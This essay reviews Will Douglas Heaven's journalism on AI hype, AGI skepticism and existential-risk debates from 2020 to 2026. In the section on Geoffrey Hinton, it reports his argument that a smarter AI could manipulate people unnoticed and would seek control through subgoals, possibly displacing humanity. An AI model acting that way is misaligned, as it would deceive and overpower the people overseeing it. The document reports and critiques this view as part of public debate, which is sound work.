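# Will Douglas Heaven on AI hype, skepticism and artificial general intelligence, 2020 to 2026

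## Who Heaven is, and what he wrote about AI before ChatGPT (2020 to November 2022)

Will Douglas Heaven is the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His author page there lists a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and says he was previously founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics, and chief technology editor at New Scientist. SXSW London, a festival that has billed him as a speaker, adds a master's degree in philosophy from University College London and 14 years as a technology journalist. Since 2020 much of his writing has dealt with hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, and with the people who believe, sell or fear those claims.

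### The terms and the camps

The largest of the claims concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match people across a wide range of mental tasks. There is no universally accepted definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a simpler test, in which a machine goes into an average American home and makes coffee. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sorted these and many other definitions. They argue that choosing among them is not purely technical, because each contains a judgment about which abilities are worth having. A program that did most office work superbly might meet OpenAI's definition but fail Wozniak's test. Anyone who says that AGI is near, or that it is a fantasy,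 should therefore say which definition they mean. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that goes beyond AGI by outperforming people across a wide range of mental tasks.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares the training to a fill-in-the-blank guessing game. The model guesses a missing word, and the training procedure compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word slightly more likely next time. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. People have argued about whether a program that predicts text well enough must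 have something like understanding, or is only very good at imitating how language sounds.

Two groups of critics worry about where this leads, and they mostly do not get on. Heaven uses the common, often unfriendly name "doomers" for people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone. They fear existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. They doubt that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers or users intend, will succeed in time for machines more capable than people. AI ethics critics stress present harms such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power, and often see talk of extinction as a distraction. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further, charging that the people loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* calls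 AGI a "vague signifier" that executives and investors present as inevitable.

Heaven has written about all of these people in several forms, and his own views are clearer in some than in others. In a reported feature, a journalist interviews people who disagree. Most of the opinions are the interviewees', and a reader has to infer the writer's from the choice of speakers and the unattributed sentences. In an essay, the writer argues for his own view in the first person. Heaven did this in 2025, when he likened AGI to a conspiracy theory; Mind Matters' *At tech mag* quoted his phrase "Here's what I think". A newsletter is short, quickly written and often personal, so it is good evidence of what the writer thought that week but weaker evidence of a settled view. Headlines in any of these forms may not reflect the writer's views, since editors often write them.

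### The 2020 feature on AGI

The most ambitious of the early pieces is an October 2020 feature, *Artificial general intelligence: Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?* In it, Heaven (2020) asked why the idea was so divisive, and whether it was a reckless, misleading dream or the ultimate goal.

He began with two believers in artificial general intelligence, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Goertzel ran Webmind, a dot-com-era startup in New York that hoped to grow a digital mind on the internet and went bankrupt in 2001, and Legg worked for him there. Legg later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" as the title for a book of essays Goertzel was editing on the subject. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought, and was its chief scientist when Heaven interviewed him. Heaven also spoke to researchers with little patience for the idea,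 among them Julian Togelius of New York University, Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, and Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance.

Heaven loosely defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that could think like a person. Legg was more precise and separated two kinds of generality. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but had to train separately for each. Legg called this "one-algorithm" generality. People have "one-brain" generality because they use the same brain to play chess and hold a conversation. No system in 2020 came close to that. Legg's distinction was useful because readers could check a system against it, which they couldn't do with Heaven's definition.

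Legg also told Heaven that the idea of AGI was "coming in from the cold". In an interview from February 2022, excerpted in *DeepMind* (2022), he recalled that ten or twelve years earlier the idea had been "lunatic fringe" and researchers would roll their eyes and walk away, though some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. Both remarks are good first-hand evidence of how researchers regarded AGI, but not evidence that it was near. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his later forecast, in which "minimal AGI" means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

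Heaven gave no date for AGI and did not declare it impossible. He objected to confidence in either direction, writing that without evidence on either side the question became a matter of faith, and he cited Togelius's comparison of the dispute to medieval arguments about angels. He ended on a friendlier note, granting that the debate at least makes researchers think about where their field is going.

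Blili-Hamelin and colleagues later listed the feature among the works of AGI's skeptics, beside those of Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru, and warned that such skeptics risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. "Skeptic" is about right for the feature's tone, but the warning is a little unfair to Heaven, who had reported that people in the field meant different things by "AGI" and had let Legg explain one of those meanings.

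### Asking for the evidence

Three months before the feature, on 20 July 2020, Heaven published a shorter and much less patient piece, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. GPT-3 was then the largest language model yet built, with 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had just begun letting selected outsiders try it, and they were posting the results online.

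Heaven took the praise for the model seriously. He described a pastiche of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome that the artist Mario Klingemann generated from little more than a title and the author's name, and web pages that the developer Sharif Shameem produced by asking for things like a button that looked like a watermelon. He also quoted the programmer John Carmack, who felt "a slight shiver" at seeing the model write code. But Heaven denied that any of this showed a mind, and attributed the output to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts".

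He had two reasons. GPT-3 made ridiculous mistakes that betrayed a lack of common sense, and even its successes read to him like cut-and-paste jobs. He described the model as a giant scrapbook of snippets from the internet, glued together on demand, but he introduced this description by conceding that it was not clear what went on inside GPT-3. The mistakes showed that the model was unreliable, but not what it lacked inside. If nobody knew how it worked, the evidence did not support calling it "completely mindless", or the claim under the headline that it brought us no closer to true intelligence.

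Heaven's judgment of the audience was sounder. "We have a low bar when it comes to spotting intelligence," he wrote, and the excitement that month supports him. The developer Arram Sabeti, whose tweet opens the article, wrote in his own post, *GPT-3*, that full AGI "might not be too far away". He also mentioned there that for about two-thirds of his examples he had picked the best of a few attempts. Readers who see only the best attempts will overrate the model, even when, as Sabeti said of his own, those attempts took little work to find.

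Heaven reported no systematic tests of his own. A month later, the same magazine published *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), in which two outside critics, Marcus and Davis, put the model through a set of trials and concluded that it had a poor grasp of reality. Not all of GPT-3's critics doubted AGI. Goertzel, a firm believer in it, wrote on 31 July in *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* that the model did not know what it was talking about. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Heaven quoted, called the hype "way too much".

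Later language models no longer make most of GPT-3's blunders, and they use the same method on a larger scale, with further training. So the forecast under the headline has held up worse than anything else in the piece.

A year later Heaven had a subject with numbers. In MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), published on 30 July, he reported what had become of the software that researchers rushed out in the pandemic's first year to help hospitals diagnose patients or predict how ill they would get. These were specialized programs, many of them trained on chest images, and not chatbots. His evidence came mainly from two large reviews:

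| Review, as Heaven reported it | What it covered | Tools examined | Fit for clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laure Wynants and colleagues, *British Medical Journal* | Diagnosing patients or predicting how sick they would get | 232 | 0 (two worth further testing) |
| Derek Driggs and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence* | Deep-learning models using medical images such as chest x-rays and CT scans | 415 | 0 |

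He also cited a June 2021 report from the Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science and AI. Participants in the institute's workshops also thought AI tools had made little if any impact on the fight against covid.

The best part of the article is its explanation of what went wrong. Doctors had gathered the data during an emergency, and developers used whatever was public. Driggs described "Frankenstein" data sets, which were stitched together from several sources and could contain the same scan twice. A developer could then unknowingly test a model on images used to train it, which made the score too high.

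Other faults led the models to rely on the wrong features of the scans. Many teams used chest scans of children as their examples of patients without covid, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Driggs's group trained a model on scans of people lying down and standing up. Because the sicker patients were more often lying down, the model learned to predict serious illness from posture. Some models relied on the font that a hospital used to label its scans, because hospitals with that font had more severe cases. These models were accurate on their test data, but that accuracy was worthless because it would disappear in a hospital with different practices.

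A subtler problem was that many scans were labeled as covid on a radiologist's judgment, so the labels included that radiologist's errors. Driggs would have preferred labels based on PCR tests. Heaven reported that nobody caught these problems sooner because AI researchers lacked the medical knowledge to spot them, medical researchers lacked the mathematics to correct for them, and academics get little career reward for testing someone else's model. Driggs thought that working with clinicians and sharing models, along with details of their training, would solve perhaps half of the problems.

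The headline continues, "None of them helped." That is somewhat stronger than the findings of the two reviews, which assessed whether tools were fit for use and did not measure what happened to patients. A few tools did reach hospitals. Wynants feared that they had done harm, but she could not find out which ones doctors were using or how, partly because some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors.

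The verdict is also limited to diagnosis and prediction. *AI Against Covid Progress Report* summarizes a survey by the biomedical engineer Maxime Nauwynck, who found that AI was disappointing in some areas of the pandemic response and had a substantial impact in others. According to *Coping with Covid*, Moderna used machine learning to optimize the mRNA sequences it tested while developing its vaccine, and the nonprofit Covid Moonshot used it to filter 14,000 candidate antiviral drugs, with four compounds expected to go on to animal trials. These examples don't make the diagnostic tools any better, but they mean the article can't support the broader conclusion that AI failed in the pandemic.

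The last of these early pieces dates from November 2022. On the 15th, Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), the company advertised that the model could summarize academic literature, solve math problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules and proteins. Users soon found that it also produced plausible but false text. Meta took the demo down on the 17th but left the code available.

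Heaven's article appeared the next day, and Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* reposted its opening. He wrote in his own voice that the episode showed Big Tech had "a blind spot about the severe limitations of large language models", and he accused Meta of hubris. He based this on a large body of published research, which had already documented that such models reproduce prejudice and assert falsehoods as facts. This argument is better than the one he made about GPT-3 because it relies on a known fault, and on Meta's advertising the model as if that fault did not exist, rather than on a theory of what goes on inside the model.

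The fault comes from the training. A model that has learned which words tend to follow one another in scientific papers will imitate their style whether or not the content is sound, and Galactica would write about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. This is a more serious defect in science than in most kinds of writing, because the style of a scientific text is part of what makes people trust it. Some people thought the outcry was unfair. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained about it publicly, and a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, questioned whether the model was dangerous at all.

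Galactica's falsehoods cannot be the whole reason it failed, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks later, also produced fluent falsehoods and stayed online. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as a source of knowledge, and they judged it by that standard.

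## After ChatGPT: extinction warnings, flawed tests and the dispute over what AI is (November 2022 to 2024)

Heaven wrote about ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released it, but treated it as a secondary story. His article, MIT Technology Review's *While everyone waits for GPT-4, OpenAI is still fixing its predecessor* (2022), opened with the growing buzz about GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to announce, and presented ChatGPT as a spin-off of GPT-3 for answering questions in conversation.

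OpenAI had used human feedback to correct some of GPT-3's flaws. People first wrote examples of good replies, and OpenAI trained an initial version on them. People then scored that version's replies, and OpenAI used the scores to train the final version through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. In one of Heaven's examples, GPT-3 went along with the idea that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015 and added that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506.

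A live demonstration for Heaven went less well. He asked about diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs about diffusion in chemistry. John Schulman of OpenAI kept correcting it and got the right answer on the fourth try. Heaven pointed out that correcting a chatbot works only for someone who can already tell that the answer is wrong. He judged ChatGPT "far from a full fix" and told readers not to believe all of GPT-4's answers either.

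Heaven was right about the fault but gave no sign that he expected such a large audience. In July 2024, he wrote in *What is AI?* that ChatGPT had become the answer to that question for millions of people.

The public argument had shifted well before then. Another writer, in a piece that OODA Loop excerpted in June 2023, wrote that in six months the talk had gone from chatbots writing funny sea shanties to AI systems causing human extinction. Heaven had mostly asked in his earlier articles whether AI worked as well as its promoters claimed, but now some of the people who had built the technology were afraid that it worked too well.

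### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

The most prominent of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google after ten years. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told Heaven, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. He now thought machines were very close to being more intelligent than people, and asked, "How do we survive that?"

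Heaven also questioned Hinton on stage that week at EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference. The transcript, MIT Technology Review's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, shows how Hinton reached his view.

Hinton started from backpropagation, a training method he had helped develop in the 1980s. Suppose a network has to recognize birds in photographs. The strengths of its connections, called weights, start out random, so given a photograph of a bird, it might put the probability that the photograph shows one at 0.5. Backpropagation sends the error backward through the network and works out how to change each weight to raise that probability to 0.501. After many such corrections, the network has its own detectors for edges, for beaks and eyes, and finally for birds. Hinton had long assumed that such models were inferior to the brain. GPT-4, released in March 2023, made him suspect that backpropagation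 was the better way to learn.

Hinton estimated that large language models had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, but that GPT-4 probably knew a thousand times as much as any one person. Copies of a digital model can also share what they learn. Ten thousand copies can each train on different data and then all adopt the average of the resulting changes. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton compared such a model to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices patterns that a doctor with a thousand patients never could.

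Heaven asked in three different ways why any of this should frighten him. As an example of GPT-4's reasoning, Hinton said he had told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. It advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Heaven said that when a chatbot made him uneasy, he just closed his laptop. Hinton replied that a much smarter machine that had read everything Machiavelli wrote could manipulate people without their noticing, much as a parent does by asking a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower.

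Heaven asked why a smart machine would want anything of its own. Hinton called this "a very good point". Evolution gave people goals they can't turn off, such as eating and avoiding pain, but machines did not evolve. Still, Hinton expected that sooner or later someone would let a machine create subgoals, which are intermediate aims that serve the goal its makers gave it. More control helps with almost any goal, so the machine would soon start seeking control.

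The case for extinction depends heavily on this step, but Heaven did not question it. He asked Hinton for the worst case rather than for evidence that a machine would behave this way or an estimate of how likely that was. Hinton said that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". MIT Sloan wrote in its report on the session that Hinton now saw AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat".

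Heaven pressed harder on what to do about it. He told Hinton that talking is easy, and asked why engineers could not build in guardrails and why the world should not simply stop. He also raised Hinton's investment in Cohere, a company that builds large language models. Hinton's answer did not address the investment. He said that stopping might be rational but would not happen while Google competed with Microsoft and the US with China. His one hope was that the US and China would cooperate, as they had on nuclear weapons, because a takeover by machines would be bad for both.

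### Why the fear spread

A month later, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven asked why so many people had come to share the fear. Hundreds had spoken up by then. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, had just published a 22-word statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Heaven that his group had chosen "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people, and it did not want anyone to think it was talking about a damaged economy.

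Heaven's explanation was that "AI doom follows AI hype," but he added that this time the Overton window, the range of views people can safely hold in public, had shifted. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, told him that there were now too many worried voices to ignore. "Ghost stories are contagious," said Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, who thought the fear was causing more fear.

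The claim about the Overton window has held up. A warning by the researcher Jacob Coxon went viral in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Hype may well explain why people started listening in 2023, but the fear of existential risk could spread for bad reasons and still be correct. Whittaker also said there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950, which is too strong. GPT-4 was some evidence for the first half of Hinton's argument, that machines might match people sooner than most researchers had expected. Her claim is more defensible for the second half, that such machines would seek control, because Hinton had given Heaven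 reasoning but no observations to support it.

The article's opening favors the critics. Heaven includes Hendrycks's explanation of his wording but not his reasons. He then quotes Yann LeCun of Meta, who calls the fear "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who calls it "an absurd use of our time", followed by Whittaker and Burrell. Heaven also describes the Center for AI Safety as "agenda-pushing", but not Data & Society or the AI Now Institute, though at least the latter has an agenda too. He had just given Hinton a long public hearing, but someone who read only the June article would see several reasons to distrust the doomers before reaching the argument that had convinced them.

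Burrell's other complaint was that talk of extinction is "a way to skim over everything that's happening in the present day". The split between doomers and AI ethics critics on this point is partly one of vocabulary and partly one of suspicion about motives. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) notes that one faction speaks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics, so a reader can often guess the camp from the words. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who, from 1953, answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. The AI industry, in this account, does the reverse and floods public debate with possible future risks.

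Doomers can reply that people can worry about both. Burrell's remark is not evidence that attention to extinction takes attention or money away from bias and labor abuses, which is an empirical question. The argument from motive also fits the people in Heaven's reporting poorly. Altman and Hassabis had companies to promote, but Hinton left his job partly so that he could speak freely. He had money in Cohere, but its chief executive dismissed the whole subject. LeCun worked for a company with an obvious interest in calming people down. People on both sides had commercial interests, so those interests are a poor guide to who is right.

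### What a test score shows

Both camps relied on beliefs about what the models could already do, and the usual evidence was test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare AI models, and in 2023 many of the most striking benchmarks were exams written for people. The best known was the American bar exam. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports that GPT-4 scored 75 percent, compared with a human average of 68 percent, which put it in the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 50 percent, which put it in the 10th.

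In August 2023 Heaven criticized this kind of evidence in *AI hype is built on high test scores. Those tests are flawed*. He asked what to make of a machine that "passes the bar exam but flunks preschool", and spent most of the article on experiments.

The simplest worry is that the answers were already in the models' training data. Past exam papers and discussions of them are all over the internet. The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 coding problems from Codeforces, a competition site. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten from after. OpenAI said that it had checked its exam questions against the training data, and for a medical exam Microsoft and OpenAI used questions from behind a paywall. Heaven replied that GPT-4 could still have been trained on similar questions.

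The psychologist Taylor Webb tried to avoid the problem by inventing new questions. He adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test often used to assess IQ, in which people work out the pattern in a series of shapes. Webb turned shape, color and position into sequences of numbers, so that no copy of his test could be in the training data. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, admired the study but thought that the numbers made the puzzle easier because solving it no longer required vision. GPT-4 did worse than people on ConceptARC, Mitchell's own test, which also used encoded shapes.

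Other researchers changed the questions slightly. A Microsoft team had asked GPT-4 how to stack some household objects stably, including a laptop and nine eggs, and received a sensible plan that put the laptop flat on the eggs. When Mitchell tried the same kind of puzzle with pudding, a toothpick, a marshmallow and a full glass of water, GPT-4 proposed balancing the glass on the marshmallow.

Michal Kosinski of Stanford tested GPT-3 for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to other people, which most children acquire between three and five. In his story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-3 correctly continued that the bag was full of popcorn and that Sam believed it was full of chocolate, which Kosinski took as a sign of at least basic theory of mind. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, then changed the story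 so that the bag was transparent or Sam could not read. Either change removes Sam's reason to expect chocolate, but GPT-3 got her beliefs wrong whenever the story needed a few extra steps of reasoning.

A person who passes a test can usually pass another one much like it, so examiners can infer a general ability from a few dozen questions. The experiments suggest that this inference was unsafe for GPT-3 and GPT-4, because they could have reached the right answer by a method that worked only for the original wording. The University of Sydney (2026) has since made the same point about law, arguing that the understanding that gets a person through the bar exam carries over to legal practice, while a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers.

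Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, proposed borrowing methods from research on animals. Researchers don't assume that a rat solves a maze as a person would. They run a series of controlled experiments to find out what information the rat is using, ruling out explanations one at a time. This is slow, and Ullman compared doing it for language models to the punishment of Sisyphus, because by the time a careful study shows that one system lacks an ability, somebody is claiming that the next system has it.

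Heaven also reported the complaint that skeptics move the goalposts. Mitchell answered that people once thought only an intelligent machine could beat a chess grandmaster, and they learned they had been wrong about chess when a number cruncher did it. That is reasonable, though it would be more convincing if skeptics said in advance what result would change their minds. Ullman did, saying he wanted to know what a model had learned and how it passed a test, as well as whether it passed.

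This article is much better than the 2020 one on GPT-3 because it rests on experiments. Both models are long out of date, and a failure by GPT-3 in 2023 is weak evidence about its successors, but Heaven's point about what a score can prove has lasted longer. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports that an MIT researcher later found a different fault in the bar result. The top-10-percent figure may have come from a comparison with people who had already failed at least once. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks and judged many of them unreliable or misleading, according to Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*. A bad test is weak evidence that a model has an ability, but it is not evidence that the ability is missing, and Heaven's article is sometimes easy to misread that way.

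### "I can't even tell you what AI is"

If test scores cannot settle the matter, the remaining option is to look inside the models. In March 2024 Heaven wrote an article on why nobody fully knows how they work. Engineers understand the training procedure well and can read every one of the billions of numbers it produces, but they cannot explain how those numbers combine to produce a particular answer.

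He returned to the problem that July in *What is AI?*, his longest treatment of the dispute, which included examples of what researchers had found. Ellie Pavlick's group at Brown University found that one language model used the same encoding to get from France to Paris as from Poland to Warsaw. When Heaven said that this almost sounded smart, Pavlick told him it was "literally a lookup table". The model had acquired this table in training, though, without anyone writing it. Anthropic, an AI company, had found patterns of activity inside its model Claude 3 that were associated with abstract ideas such as deception and bias. Chris Olah, who worked on the study, admitted that his team did not know what the model did with them.

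Heaven began the essay by defining AI as a catchall term for technologies that make computers do things people think require intelligence when a person does them, such as recognizing faces, driving cars and writing sentences. But he soon wrote, "I can't even tell you what AI is," and added that the people making it couldn't either. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the definition covers which programs people call AI but leaves open whether any of them is intelligent or only does what intelligent people do.

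The main believer in Heaven's account was Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, who co-wrote the paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Bubeck had begun as something of a skeptic, because earlier models failed at middle-school math. GPT-4 solved the problems and wrote a proof in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It also added a horn to a unicorn drawn in computer code, which Bubeck took as a sign that it understood what the code depicted. Heaven set out the objections fully. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. Online forums about drawing animals in the same code already existed. One group found that the public version could draw a passable unicorn in another coding language but could not rotate it by 90 degrees. Microsoft was also selling products built on GPT-4.

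Heaven contrasted Bubeck's view with that of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. She and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus that is brilliant at spotting patterns listens in. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. The octopus can manage small talk, but it has no idea what a coconut or a bear is, so it cannot give a useful answer when the islander asks it to build a coconut catapult or calls for help because a bear is attacking her.

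The story shows how a listener can supply meaning that the speaker lacks. It works less well as a prediction about GPT-4, because the octopus has overheard two people, while GPT-4 trained on a large part of the internet, including plenty of advice about bears. The two sides disagree about whether that much text can substitute for experience of the world. Pavlick, whom Heaven placed in a "wait-and-see camp" with Olah, thought researchers had found things in the models that they had not expected. Olah found the evidence hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Bender's view, in which a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to what they mean.

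Heaven gives Bender and Bubeck a comparably serious hearing, but not the doomers. He never restates Hinton's argument about control, which readers would have to go back to the interview to find. He explains the fear mostly through the beliefs of the people who hold it, drawing on Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a conflict over the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it to a cluster of techno-utopian ideologies, some of which they link to eugenics. Heaven concedes that few people would subscribe to these ideologies in their extreme forms, but he writes that "doomerism is part of the spin".

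He ended with his own opinion, repeating a line from 2020 that "the greatest trick AI ever pulled was convincing the world it exists". He was still skeptical of many claims because people are quick to see intelligence in anything that behaves the right way. He did not think AI was humanlike, but he had retreated a little since 2020. The headline of his GPT-3 article that year described the model as "completely mindless", while in 2024 he used those words to summarize what Bender and Koller believe. He told readers that they would have to decide for themselves whether there was anything more than math in the machine.

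## The 2025 essay comparing AGI to a conspiracy theory

Heaven was much more definite about AGI, the industry's largest promise, on 30 October 2025 than he had been fifteen months earlier in *What is AI?*. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) wrote that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory", and that it might be the most consequential one of the age.

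Heaven wrote that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy, that the analogy is imperfect, and that the field's results are often "jaw-dropping". With these qualifications, he is describing how people hold a belief, and he can be right about that even if the belief turns out to be true. He was much less careful when he called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", which is a claim about machines and needs a different kind of evidence.

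### From the fringe to OpenAI

Heaven's account of AGI begins with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg in the early 2000s, when most researchers thought it was a crackpot idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, first hoped for superintelligence and later feared it, and founded an institute to work on it. The investor Peter Thiel funded both that institute and DeepMind, Legg's company. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made concern about superintelligence respectable with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The following year Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which made AGI its official purpose. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings.

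One reader complained that Heaven had left out Ray Kurzweil, who published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. A Lawfare review of a book by Adam Becker, another critic of these ideas, includes Kurzweil in a similar history, along with Yudkowsky and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Because Kurzweil wrote for a mass audience, leaving him out makes enthusiasm for AGI look more confined to a small circle than it was.

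Heaven's history is convincing as an account of who influenced whom. But it doesn't count against the idea of AGI, because good ideas can also spend years on the fringe. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them.

### The three traits

Heaven named three traits that belief in AGI shares with conspiracy theories: it is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, it promises a better future to those who uncover hidden truths, and it offers salvation from the horrors of the world. He drew on scholars for support, including Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes Cohen's remark that the popular imagination around AGI contains "forms of magical thinking".

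Salvation is the part of the comparison that fits AGI best. AI executives have promised cures for most diseases and an age of abundance, and Heaven treated the doomers' beliefs as the dark version of the same faith: "When those people are not shilling for utopia, they're saving us from hell."

The comparison is weakest on hidden truths. Heaven wrote that researchers who take AGI for granted seem to know something he doesn't, and that nobody had ever been able to tell him what it was. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News replied that the researchers had told him repeatedly, and gave the example of *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, which Heaven himself discusses. Aschenbrenner may be wrong, but he published his reasons for expecting progress to continue, and anyone can check them.

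Another commenter liked much of the essay but objected that it blurred religious and doomsday thinking with conspiracy thinking: "There's nobody conspiring on the other side of AGI." Conspiracy theorists normally claim that a secret group is behind events, and believers in AGI don't. Heaven's three traits would also describe many religious movements that expect the end of the world, which would have been the better comparison.

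Near the end of the essay, Heaven asked whether there were "shadowy puppet masters" after all, namely the people who had pushed AGI hardest, and answered that the myth serves the kings of Silicon Valley more than anybody else. He was having some fun with the conspiracy-theory form, but inferring who is responsible from who benefits is the step that conspiracy theorists usually take, and it needs the same scrutiny here.

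Heaven also described the harm he thinks belief in AGI does. It now supports the profits of some of the world's most valuable companies, and so arguably the US stock market, and it justifies "dizzying down payments" on power plants and data centers. It also distorts policy, because governments prepare for a hypothetical machine, and takes attention away from problems that people could solve with the means they have.

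It is easy to believe that the idea of AGI diverts attention. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein told Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's former AI adviser, that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had told him AGI was about to happen. It is harder to establish how much money the idea diverts, because companies also build data centers to run the chatbots and coding tools that people already pay for. A critic would have to estimate how much these companies would have spent without any hope of AGI.

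### A term with too many definitions

The essay conflates three claims that need separate support: that AGI is ill-defined, that belief in it resists evidence, and that intelligence is not something engineers can scale up.

Heaven had made the same complaint about definitions on the radio almost seven months earlier, on 4 April 2025. In Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025), the host asked him what AGI means, and he replied, "I have no idea." He then gave the usual definition, a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as a human, and asked what a cognitive task is, what it means to do one as well as a human, and how many a system would have to do.

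The other guest, Rumman Chowdhury, who works on responsible AI, thought the vagueness was deliberate. She said that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as $200 billion in revenue, and Heaven called this "probably the best definition of AGI we have", because at least it was precise. The companies' leaked agreement actually set the threshold at $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press. Either threshold would be easy to check but a poor measure of what the machine could do.

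The term is vague, and Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likewise found definitions "all over the map". But some believers can be quite exact. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. People could argue about borderline jobs, but they would know roughly what to count.

The vagueness of the term AGI is also a problem for skeptics as well as believers, because nobody can dismiss AGI as a dream without being able to say what it is. Heaven had this problem on the radio, when he said that he didn't think AGI was coming anytime soon and added that he wasn't really sure what it would be when it came.

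He was milder on air than in the essay. He said he was "constantly awed" by the technology, and he worried about coming across as a "naysaying crank" after championing it for more than a decade. He wanted people to talk about the AI that exists. He was just as impatient with the doomers, however. He disliked their "weird sense of inevitability" and said, "We don't have to make this."

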